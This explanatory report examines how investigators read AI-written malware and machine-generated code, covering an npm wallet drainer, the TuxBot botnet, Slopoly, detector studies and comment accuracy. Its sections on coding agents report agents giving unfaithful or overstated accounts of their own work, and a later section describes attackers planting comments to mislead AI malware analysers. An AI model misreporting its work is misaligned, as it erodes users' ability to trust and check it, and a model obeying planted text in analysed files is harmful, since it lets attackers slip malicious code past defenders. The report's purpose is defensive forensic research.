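In one case from July 2025, a program's criminal purpose was explicit in the names inside it. McCarty's *Threat actor uses AI to create a better crypto wallet drainer* describes `@kodane/patch-manager`, a package on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The package's description presented it as a cache manager for "license validation and registry optimization", but the title in its source code was "ENHANCED STEALTH WALLET DRAINER".

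A wallet drainer takes cryptocurrency from other people's wallets. This one searched the machine for wallet files and sent most of the funds to a fixed address, leaving enough to cover the transfer fee. One of its files was called `sweeper.js`, and its control server also had "sweeper" in its address. "Sweeping" a wallet means moving out everything in it, but on its own the word could also describe a program that clears temporary files. The title is much harder to explain innocently, and it matches what the code does.

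During installation, a script renamed the package's files and put them in hidden folders that resembled npm's own cache. The running programs were called `connection-pool.js` and `transaction-cache.js`, so an investigator who examined file names on the victim's disk would have seen nothing alarming. This is a practical reason to keep the package as it arrived, since an investigator could still read the title there.

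Language traces can therefore disagree, and it helps to ask who was meant to read each one. The public description was meant to persuade developers to install the package. The title in the source code was probably meant for the author, or was left over from the author's work with a model. McCarty thinks Claude wrote the code, partly because Claude tends to call anything it has modified "enhanced". The package was downloaded more than 1,500 times in the two days before npm marked it as malicious.

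### How much a reader loses without names

Reading 600 payloads by hand is tedious, so a security team may well have an LLM summarise them. Several experiments have measured how much LLMs depend on names when they read code.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise code before and after renaming. The code came from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes (bundles of related functions) written for realistic tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming contests. GPT-4o, one of the four models, also scored each summary from 0 to 100 on how well it captured the code's purpose and behaviour.

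| Model | ClassEval classes, original names | Renamed | Contest code, original names | Renamed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o's summary identified the game and described how a player wins. After renaming, its summary went line by line through the updates to a grid and did not identify the code as a game. Many other summaries changed in the same way, from stating the code's purpose to describing its steps correctly without explaining what they were for.

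Contest code lost far less, partly because there was less to remove. Its variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval. Contest problems also tend to have well-known solutions that a model can recognise from the code's structure. Malicious scripts are probably closer to ClassEval, because their purpose depends on what the files, accounts and databases mean to their owner.

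Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested models on code whose names they had replaced either with placeholders such as `var0` or with misleading names from an unrelated piece of code. In one test, a model had to decide whether a description matched the code. In another, it had to choose between the correct description and the description of the code that the misleading names came from. Guessing would score 50% in both.

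| Test and model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does it match? Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| Does it match? DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| Does it match? GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Which of two? Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| Which of two? DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Which of two? GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

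With placeholders, these three models made almost all their mistakes by rejecting a correct description. When they had to choose between two descriptions, they did as well as before, so they could still recover enough of the purpose from the code. Misleading names were worse and led the models to the wrong description in roughly a quarter of cases. An analyst should therefore worry more about a confident summary of code whose names might be false than about a summary of code with meaningless names, which may just be vague.

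The effect of changing names depends on the question. When Shen and colleagues asked what type of data a variable held, and the surrounding lines were enough to tell, changing the variable's name moved accuracy by at most about three percentage points, sometimes upwards. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested predicting a function's exact output. Plain renaming made little difference to the best of their small models (63.8% before, 64.2% after), or to the 50 students in an earlier study used for comparison (40.5% and 38.7%). Misleading names lowered the model's accuracy to 51.8%.

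LLMs also recognise known patterns fairly reliably when names are random. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), the share of algorithms that LLMs found fell by only four to five percentage points with random names. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested detectors of malicious Python packages after replacing names in the packages with random 32-character strings. One detector, which first has an LLM describe what the code does, lost 2.5 points of accuracy, falling to 96.5%. Another, which relied on measured features of the code, lost 23 points.

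That detector could still use the names of outside functions and commands, which renaming leaves in place. These are often the most revealing words in a malicious package. If a script downloads a file and runs it, the words for "download" and "run" are still there whatever the author called the variables.

The experiments suggest that an LLM can still report what code does without names, but has more trouble telling what the code is for. The models in the two main experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the losses may have changed. GPT-4o scored its own summaries in the first experiment, which may have affected its absolute scores but doesn't explain why its score fell furthest.

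### How heavily human malware authors comment

Sysdig considers JADEPUFFER's commentary remarkable because human attackers do not annotate throwaway commands this way. Data on how much human malware authors normally comment helps in judging that claim. Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026), in *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, examined the leaked source code of 658 malware projects. They could measure commenting in only 463, because their tool did not support some languages, including C# and Go.

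In the median malware project, 13% of lines were comments, and the mean was 21%. The medians for harmless software were higher: 26% for popular Python packages, 27% for popular npm packages and 29% for open-source security tools. Vouvoutsis and colleagues suggest that malware authors leave out explanations to avoid helping analysts, or rivals who might copy the code. But they acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the programming languages, since much of the malware was in C and C++ while the packages were in Python and JavaScript.

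Human malware authors comment less than other programmers, but about one line in eight (13 per cent) is still a comment. That is more than the median of one line in thirteen that Kraishan measured for Claude Code. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers whole projects and the other covers proposed changes, but they show that counting comments is a poor way to tell a human attacker from an agent.

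The study doesn't settle Sysdig's claim either, because the leaked projects are programs that someone developed and kept. JADEPUFFER's payloads were commands to run once, which a human has even less reason to explain. A fair comparison would need recordings of human attackers typing commands. Someone would also have to separate the comments that give reasons from those that are only labels, since Vouvoutsis and colleagues counted comment lines without classifying their content. Until then, there is no figure for how often human attackers write down why one database is worth more than another.

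## Checking whether the comments are true

A comment is its author's claim about the code, and nothing ensures that the code matches it. If someone changed the `>` to `<` in the size test of the script that lists large files, Python would still run the script without an error. The script would list small files, each preceded by the message "Large file found:", while its docstring still described files "above a size limit".

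A comment can influence the code a model writes after it, because the model continues from the text already there. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took comments that stronger models had written for contest problems and put them at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the share of problems solved by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, which suggests that the weaker models tended to follow what they read. This is some reason to expect a comment to agree with the code below it, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree.

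A comment's appearance is little help in checking whether it is true. Pan and colleagues compared 88 models' successes and failures on the same kind of problem and found that, for most models, the amount and placement of comments were at most weakly related to success.

Comparing a comment with the code can show that the comment is false, but it seldom shows why. It may be an honest error, for example because the model described what it meant to write, or because someone later changed the code without updating the comment. Or someone may have written the comment to mislead readers.

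### TuxBot's password module

TuxBot v3 Evolution is a framework for running a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Its operators can rent the network out to customers who want to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in July 2026. The team had recovered the full source code, so it could compare the comments with the code beneath them.

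The developer had used an LLM for much of the work, including converting existing attack code to TuxBot's format, and had left the model's reasoning in the files. One comment is about what to do "If the user insists" on including everything. Another reads "I created them so I should know?" A third, "Wait, where is the command?", was written when the model found that a script it was converting didn't work.

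The most instructive file handles passwords for the server that controls the botnet. Like Nacos in the JADEPUFFER attack, the server stores a hash of each password. Three hashing methods matter here. Argon2id is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory, which makes it expensive to guess passwords in bulk. PBKDF2 is an older method that repeats a simpler calculation many times and needs hardly any memory. SHA-256 is a fast general-purpose hash that programmers can put in a loop to slow it down. The file contains:

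1. a header, a section title and a comment above the hashing function, all of which name Argon2id
2. a comment inside the function, which explains that the program hasn't imported the Argon2 library and will use "our enhanced PBKDF2" as a strong alternative
3. a call to a function named `deriveKeyEnhanced`, which does the hashing
4. a line that writes out the result in the standard Argon2id format, beginning with `$argon2id$`.

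Unit 42 concludes that the code uses loops of SHA-256. PBKDF2 often runs SHA-256 in a loop, and Unit 42 describes the code both ways, so the comment inside the function may be roughly right. The three comments that name Argon2id are wrong under either description.

This could waste an investigator's time. Suppose the police seize the server's database and try to recover its users' passwords. The label `$argon2id$` would lead their software to compute Argon2id for every guess, and it would never find a match, even when the guess was right. Like a comment, the label is only text that the model wrote. A better check is to run the function on a known password and compare the result with that of a standard Argon2id library, using the same settings.

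This was probably an honest error, since the developer had nothing to gain from weak protection on the botnet's own accounts. Unit 42 attributes it to the model hallucinating that it had implemented Argon2id and the developer not checking.

The comment inside the function was the least formal of the four and came closest to the truth. It also contradicted the header. When two comments about the same lines contradict each other, at least one is false, so the reader knows to check those lines.

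### A disclaimer and a menu

The roughly 60 C files in TuxBot's bot directory all start with the same disclaimer, that the code is "for educational and authorized security research only". According to Unit 42, the model complied with the request for botnet code but added the disclaimer, and the developer never removed it.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the disclaimer is false. The program has a list of 1,496 username and password pairs for breaking into devices, and its control panel limits how many attacks each user can run at once. Samples have also appeared outside the archive, first in January 2026 and then six more in April. The disclaimer appears sixty times, but repeating the same claim doesn't make it stronger evidence.

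TuxBot's names are unreliable too. The control panel's menu gives a total of 92 attack methods. The bot recognises 78 attack commands but passes them to only six routines. One of those routines handles 47 of the commands. A customer who orders a flood of web page requests gets a flood of connection requests instead. A defender who prepared for everything on the menu would be preparing for several attacks that this version can't carry out.

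A comment can also describe the code accurately without showing what happened in an attack. TuxBot contains 16 complete functions for exploiting flaws in various devices. Unit 42 judges that they would work, but no other part of the program calls them, so an accurate comment above one of them would describe an exploit that was never used on any victim.

All of this applies only to the archived version. Unit 42 found a live control server whose greeting differs from the one in the source code, and takes this as a sign that the operator runs a modified and perhaps more complete build. Its analysts repaired several of the broken features with a few requests to an LLM, so the operator could have done the same.

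### Good evidence of authorship, poor evidence of function

TuxBot's comments are strong evidence that a machine wrote much of the code. People don't usually interrupt themselves in a comment, refer to "the user" who gave them the task, or wonder whether they remember their own files. This evidence comes from how the comments are written, so it holds even if what they say is false. The disclaimer is weaker evidence, because people who publish hacking tools often add one too.

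What the code does is a separate question, and comments help answer it only if they are accurate. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a case where the same phrase helps with the first question but misleads about what the code does. X-Force, IBM's security research team, found a PowerShell script on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026 and named it Slopoly. Comments in the script describe it as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client".

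That phrase makes several claims, and they don't all fail together:

- "C2", short for command and control, is accurate. The script reported to the attackers' server every 30 seconds and asked for new commands every 50.
- "Persistence" fits what happened. A scheduled task kept the script running, and the attackers had access to the server for more than a week.
- "Polymorphic" is false. Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid recognition, and Slopoly has no means of doing so.

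X-Force treats the false word as a strong sign that an LLM wrote the script, along with its many comments, careful error handling and accurate variable names. That is plausible, though people who sell malware exaggerate too. A defender who took the word at face value might decide that searching for fixed pieces of the script was pointless. (The tool that generated Slopoly may vary some names and settings from copy to copy, but X-Force notes that many malware builders do this.)

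### How often text and code disagree

Several studies have measured mismatches between comments and code in ordinary software development. Their results range from under 2% to more than a third, mostly because they counted different things.

The lowest figure is for descriptions of pull requests. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The rate was 0.4% for Devin and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

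This method caught only 55% of the serious mismatches in 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, and 74% of the ones it flagged were real. Correcting for both errors would raise the overall rate to about 2.4%, if the method did equally well on the full set. It also counts partial mismatches as matches. It never checks how the code works, so a description that named Argon2id above TuxBot's password module could pass.

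Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partial and serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that the agent had not made. The researchers advise reviewers to check for empty changes and markers of unfinished work, so some of the claimed changes may be plans that the agent never carried out. In another 22%, the description left out significant changes. Omissions are at least as worrying for an investigator, because checking the comments can't reveal an action that no comment mentions.

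The figure is much higher for the reports that agents write when they finish a piece of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with the conversation and the record of commands, and found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The paper also tested an automatic checker on 2,356 individual claims, about a fifth of which were unfaithful, as calculated from the checker's reported scores.

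A claim counts as unfaithful here if the records contradict it or don't contain enough evidence to support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The developers also chose to log their sessions publicly, so they may not be typical. Even so, the rate is high enough that a reader can't rely on an agent's account of its own work without checking it.

In one example, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. When the user restarted the program, the same errors came back, because the new code had discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit, but it reported the result it expected as if it had already happened. Of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users objected,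 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

Newer agents may not be improving as fast at reporting their own work accurately as at other things. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved the agent reporting its own work inaccurately. The episodes became less common over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reporting grew.

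The closest evidence on comments themselves, rather than reports or pull requests, is older. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had three models write comments for 180 Java functions and checked all 540 by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained an inaccurate statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model. In one case, a model wrote that a function would stop with an error if a certain number was not positive, but the code a few lines below returned "not a number". Today's models are far more capable, so these rates are probably too high for them. The models in the study were also describing other people's code, and models may make different mistakes about their own.

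*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) ran a classifier over human and LLM comments. It flagged 15% of the human comments as inconsistent with the code, but no more than 4% of those by any of six LLMs. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.52%, which is hard to reconcile with the errors Kang and colleagues found by hand in a fifth of GPT-4's comments. One possible explanation is that such classifiers miss the mistakes LLMs make. Kang and colleagues tried nine automatic measures, four of them designed to check comments against code, and none gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments.

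Measures of similarity have the same weakness. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that descriptions resembled the code changes slightly more in agents' pull requests than in human ones (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure, 0.83 against 0.78 on another). But a description can share many words with the code and still be false, as in the case of TuxBot's password module, where the word "argon2id" appears many times.

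The age of comments probably explains part of the human error rate, because people change code and forget to update the comments. Agents' comments will age too. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026), 63% of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. Many of those changes may not have needed a documentation update, and the study didn't cover comments inside the code, so the figure suggests how errors could build up but doesn't measure how many comments are wrong.

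None of these figures comes from malware. Comments in malware could be less accurate if attackers don't review the model's output, as TuxBot's developer didn't.

### Text meant to mislead the reader

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that attackers have planted comments in malicious files to disrupt AI-based malware analysis. LLMs are vulnerable to this because they cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they are supposed to examine.

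The rule for defenders is to treat all text in a file as untrusted data. It can be evidence, but it must never decide how the analysis proceeds. In practice:

- Give the model that reads the file no power to approve it, close an alert or run commands.
- Treat a refusal to analyse the file as a reason to escalate it to a person. The same goes for an analysis that stops early or skips part of the file. None of these results means that the file is clean.
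- Have a separate program remove the comments, and run the analysis again on what is left. If the two verdicts differ, a person should find out why.

The second analysis can still be misled, because printed messages and names remain in the code. Shen and colleagues found that misleading names can fool a model too.

A false comment does not prove that someone planted it. Planting is more likely if believing the comment would lead a reader to do something that helps the author, as with the public description of the npm wallet drainer. TuxBot's references to Argon2id would not have helped its author in this way. Planted text can also point to the wrong author, so a name or language in a comment does not prove who wrote the code.

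### The confirmation test

For each comment that matters to a conclusion, a reviewer can identify which observable action would confirm it and check whether anyone saw that action. The table shows this check for comments from the cases so far.

| Text | What would confirm it | Seen? |
|---|---|---|
| "convert first" (large-file script) | The code multiplies the limit by 1,000,000 before comparing sizes | Yes |
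| "so that someone can review them" (large-file script) | Someone opens the list and reviews the files | Unknown: the code can't show it |
| "Create new admin user" (JADEPUFFER) | A new administrator account in Nacos | Yes |
| Argon2id (TuxBot) | The same result as a standard Argon2id library | No: Unit 42 found a different method |
| "Polymorphic" (Slopoly) | The script changes its own code as it runs | No: it has no means of doing so |
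| "authorized security research" (TuxBot) | Permission from the owners of the devices | No sign of any |

The action used to check a comment has to be independent of it. A printed "OK" or a label such as `$argon2id$` comes from the same author as the comment, so it can't confirm the comment by itself. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but a later check found a formatting error.

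The evidence also has to come from the right version and machine. Another agent in the same study reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the older version, and the new one hadn't started.

If an action is "not seen" in records that would have captured it, the comment is probably false. If nobody was recording that kind of action, the question stays open. For example, investigators can rule out JADEPUFFER's claim to have backed up the victim's data only if someone kept a complete record of outgoing traffic.

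A team with hundreds of payloads could have a model make the first pass. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with GPT-6 Astra. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims in a report when it was simply asked whether it could find any. A second version was built around their categories of error and had to compare each claim with the records and give its evidence. It caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Both versions could search the full record of the work, and neither was tested on text written to deceive it.

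Running the code is often the most direct way to check a comment about its behaviour. Kang and colleagues had an LLM turn comments into small tests, then ran them. Tests based on accurate comments passed more often than tests based on comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour. Analysts should run suspicious code only on an isolated machine. Running the code can't show whether a claim about its purpose, such as TuxBot's disclaimer, is true. An analyst has to judge that from what the operator did with the code.

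## Deciding whether a machine wrote the code, with and without its comments

A comment like TuxBot's "Wait, where is the command?" leaves little doubt that a model wrote the file. Most machine-written code contains nothing so obvious, and anyone can delete comments, so a detector must usually rely on weaker evidence.

### Four kinds of detector, from cheap to expensive

Searching for telltale text takes almost no computing power. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) found that about 5,000 of 500,000 code samples had the name of the programming language, such as "python", alone on a line before the code. They think the models were imitating Markdown, a text format in which writers label each block of code with its language. But the collection had about 262,000 machine-written samples, so a search for this line could find at most 2% of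 them.

They also wrote a rule that flags a sample if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary language. It caught about 10% of the machine-written training samples and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human-written ones. Rules like these, including the phrase rules that Arctic Wolf uses for malware, miss most machine-written code but can have very few false alarms.

A classifier trained on measured features takes a little more work. A program counts features such as comment lines, blank lines and levels of nesting, and the classifier learns from labelled samples how to combine the counts. It runs on an ordinary processor, and an analyst can see which counts led to a decision. Yotkova and colleagues began with about 30 features and kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in the comments that are verbs.

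A fine-tuned neural classifier starts as a model already trained on a large amount of code or text. Its developers then train it further on samples labelled "human" or "machine", and it learns from these which features to use. This takes specialised hardware. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) lists about 1,140 hours of graphics processor time for its experiments.

The last kind scores how predictable the code is to another model. It needs no labelled samples, so it is easy to set up, but every sample has to go through a model that may have billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). For a team with millions of files to check, this kind needs the most computing power.

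### The comment-to-code ratio

Many detectors of the second kind use this measure:

comment-to-code ratio = comment lines ÷ code lines

Here is a ten-line example that adds up the sizes of some files:

```python
# Add up the sizes of the reports
from pathlib import Path

total = 0  # in bytes
for path in Path("reports").iterdir():
    # Skip folders
    if path.is_file():
        total += path.stat().st_size

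print(total)
```

Lines 1, 4 and 6 contain comments, and lines 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 contain code. Line 4 counts as both, and the two blank lines count as neither. The ratio of comment lines to code lines is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Yotkova and colleagues used the share of all lines that are comments, which would be 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3.

Deleting the comments leaves all six lines of code and reduces the ratio to zero. The detector may classify a ratio of zero as human or machine-written, depending on which model's code it was trained on.

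### Eight classifiers and one shared feature

Rahman and colleagues sampled 20,000 Python functions and 20,000 classes from public projects and gave each one's docstring to four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-OSS, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept only the tasks for which all four returned complete, valid code, so that no model's results came from easier tasks than another's. This left 14,485 functions and 11,913 classes, each with one human version and four machine versions.

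They measured 18 properties of each function and 39 of each class, then removed properties that largely duplicated others, which left between 6 and 12. They then trained eight classifiers, one for each model's functions and one for each model's classes.

The AUC ranged from 0.68 for Claude 3 Haiku's functions to 0.96 for GPT-3.5's. The classifiers for the three models other than GPT-3.5 all scored 0.83 or lower. Many earlier studies tested mainly GPT-3.5 and often reported an AUC above 0.90, so their results are weak evidence of how easy it is to detect code from newer models.

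Rahman and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, to find out what the classifiers relied on. The comment-to-code ratio was the only feature that all eight classifiers used, and it was among the three most important in seven of them. In the eighth, the classifier for Claude 3 Haiku's classes, the average number of code lines mattered most.

The ratio's importance ranged from 0.18 for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions to 3.80 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 comments less than people do, but GPT-OSS comments more in its classes, so a rule such as "few comments means a machine" would work for GPT-3.5 and fail for GPT-OSS's classes.

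Comments also mattered less in larger pieces of code. On average, the comment features accounted for 45% of the total importance for functions but only 25% for classes, where spacing, size and links to other classes mattered more.

Rahman and colleagues compared their classifiers with GPTZero, a general-purpose commercial detector. GPTZero had the higher AUC in four of the eight settings. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it detected only 15% to 64% of the machine-written samples, while their classifiers detected 61% to 87%. The comparison favours their classifiers because each had trained on code from the model it had to detect.

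An investigator rarely knows which model to look for. Rahman and colleagues suggest running all the classifiers and taking a majority vote, but they did not test this. The vote could fail if only the classifier for the model that wrote the code flags it, because the others would outvote it.

Their classifiers' AUC fell by an average of 0.26 on newer code, which consisted of 846 functions and 555 classes from repositories created after 2024. Two classifiers did worse than guessing, including the one for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions, which had an AUC of 0.37. Rahman and colleagues suggest that code may have changed over time, that the newer samples may differ in length and complexity, or that the models may have seen the older projects in training, which could have inflated the original scores. Another possibility is that AI tools wrote parts of some of the "human" code from 2025 onwards.

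### What happens when someone deletes the comments

Rahman and colleagues also tested the case where a developer deletes all the comments from generated code and presents the rest as their own work. They set the comment features of every machine-written test sample to zero, left the human samples unchanged and reran the same classifiers.

| Classifier | AUC with comments | AUC after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
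| GPT-3.5, functions | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5, classes | 0.887 | 0.903 |
| GPT-OSS, functions | 0.795 | 0.850 |
| GPT-OSS, classes | 0.808 | 0.490 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, functions | 0.681 | 0.985 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, classes | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, functions | 0.714 | 0.994 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, classes | 0.806 | 0.788 |

One classifier dropped to the level of guessing. The other seven improved or stayed about the same.

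Removing comments helped some classifiers. The classifier for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions, for example, had learned to treat few comments as a sign of machine-written code, so deleting the remaining comments made the code look even more like the machine-written samples it had trained on. The same happened with the functions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

The classifier for GPT-OSS's classes had apparently learned the opposite, that many comments point to a machine. Once the comments were gone, it took the code for human work, and the share of machine-written classes it caught fell from 75% to 31%. None of its other features was strong enough to correct the mistake. (One passage in the paper gives GPT-OSS's classes a lower comment-to-code ratio than human ones, which doesn't fit this explanation. But the collapse is hard to explain if the classifier had associated few comments with a machine.)

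The remaining four classifiers changed little because they relied mostly on other features. For Claude Haiku 4.5's classes, the most important feature was the average number of blank lines, and for GPT-3.5's classes it was the depth of nesting.

The large improvements probably overstate what a defender would see in practice. Every human function in the test had a docstring, which the measuring tool apparently counts as a comment. Once the machine-written functions had no comments, that alone was almost enough to tell them from the human ones. In ordinary projects, a lot of human code has no comments either. The median human pull request in Kraishan's data had none, so a detector that treated their absence as a sign of a machine would raise many false alarms.

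The collapse is the more useful result for a defender because it shows that deleting comments, which takes no skill, can defeat a detector that relies mainly on them. A good AUC on commented code doesn't reveal this weakness, since this classifier had scored higher than four of the seven that did not collapse.

### Removing comments from everything first

A defender can instead remove the comments from all samples, human-written and machine-written, both before training the detector and before using it. The detector then can't depend on comments, so an evader gains nothing by deleting them.

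Earlier studies suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much. Rahman and colleagues report that GPTSniffer, a neural classifier for code by ChatGPT, was more accurate when its developers removed comments first. In 2024, Idialu and colleagues removed features that are easy to manipulate, such as empty lines and spacing, from their classifier, and its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.89.

Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, tested GPTSniffer and five detectors designed for prose on Python, Java and C++ code from four models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. All of them performed poorly. The best of the researchers' own detectors had an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the cases sought that a detector finds:

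F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They then ran ablations, tests that remove one kind of information at a time to see how much a detector relies on it. They made versions of the code without comments, versions with uniform variable names, and versions with uniform method names.

Suh et al. and Rahman et al. both removed the comments after the models had written the code, which isolates the effect of the comments because the rest of the code stays the same. Asking a model to write without comments is a different test, since the request could also change the names it chooses or how it structures the code.

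### Predictability, given a guess at the task

Detectors for prose often measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because text written by one model tends to be predictable to others. This works less well for code, because the rules of a programming language make much of the code predictable whoever wrote it, and the rest depends heavily on what the program is for.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* deals with the second problem by guessing the program's purpose first. If the model knows the task, most of what remains uncertain is how the author chose to write the code, and on that point machine-written code should be easier to predict. The method has five steps:

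1. Give the code to a fairly small open model, CodeLlama, and ask it to write a task description that would lead an LLM to produce similar code. For the ten-line example, it might write "Add up the sizes of the files in a folder."
2. Put this description in front of the code and run the model over both. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. Calculate the entropy at each position, which measures how uncertain the model was.
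4. Average the entropy over the code tokens. The tokens in the task description and the comments don't count towards the average, though the model still reads them.
5. Repeat with other guesses at the task, up to four in most of the experiments, and average the results. If the final score is above a chosen threshold, classify the code as human, and otherwise as machine-written.

The formula for entropy is:

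H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to token v, and the sum covers every token in its vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has 90% and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33 because the next token is more predictable.

The researchers tested the method on 500 beginners' problems in Python, with solutions by people and by seven models. Comments stayed in the code for these results, and the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama did the scoring:

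| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---:|
| Entropy without a task | 0.56 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.75 |
| Best earlier method run with the same model | 0.77 |
| Entropy with one guessed task | 0.92 |
| Entropy with four guessed tasks | 0.94 |

Plain likelihood is the average log probability the model gave the tokens in the code. The guessed task made by far the largest difference, raising the result for entropy from near chance to 0.92.

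The paper also includes a test on code with the comments removed. The method's average AUC on one benchmark was reportedly about 0.94, compared with about 0.71 for plain likelihood. That result would fit the design, because the method never scores comments and uses them only as hints about the code that follows. The guessed task can replace some of those hints.

This is attractive to someone who expects attackers to delete comments. But the purpose of a short exercise is easy to guess, while that of a fragment of a larger program may not be. Models from 2024 or earlier also wrote the test code, so the results don't show how well the method would work on code by the models of late 2026.

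### SemEval-2026 Task 13

A detector's developers usually test it on code much like its training data. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describe a competition that deliberately avoided this. SemEval is a yearly workshop where research teams build systems for the same task and compare results. This task had three parts:

- Subtask A, with 81 entries: decide whether a person or a machine wrote the code.
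- Subtask B, with 34 entries: say which family of models wrote it, if any.
- Subtask C, with 32 entries: separate human code, machine code, hybrids of the two, and code by models that someone had trained or prompted to write like a person.

The training data for subtask A consisted of 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems, 91.5% of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test set had another 500,000 samples and added Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as code from research and production software.

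The official measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Random guessing scores 0.5 in subtask A. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned version of the code model CodeBERT, scored only 0.305.

Two of the strongest published results came from neural classifiers. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports 0.845 on the test set, and *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports 0.789 on the official leaderboard with an LLM trained to answer with a single token. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) reports a sixth-place score of 0.737.

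The lightweight system by Yotkova and colleagues finished in the top 15%. One version combined the two comment features with a measure of syntax errors near the end of the file and scored 0.64, almost the same as their best version. Two comment features and a few rules therefore beat most entries, many of which presumably used much larger models, though a score of 0.64 is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

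Neural classifiers could look almost perfect on familiar code and then fail on the test set:

| Detector | Macro-F1 on familiar code | Macro-F1 on test code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chauhan and Nur's system | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.975 | 0.494 |
| CodeRankLLM | 0.953 | 0.336 |

The last three rows show Yotkova and colleagues' results for classifiers built on existing code models. The test figures come from an early set of only 1,000 samples. Yotkova and colleagues attribute the lower test scores to the change of programming languages. Indentation, for example, is part of Python's syntax, so what a classifier learns from it may not apply to C# or JavaScript.

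The difference in length between machine-written and human code also varies by programming language. Ispas and Nisioi found that machine-written samples in the training data were longer than human ones in Python, but shorter in C++ and Java.

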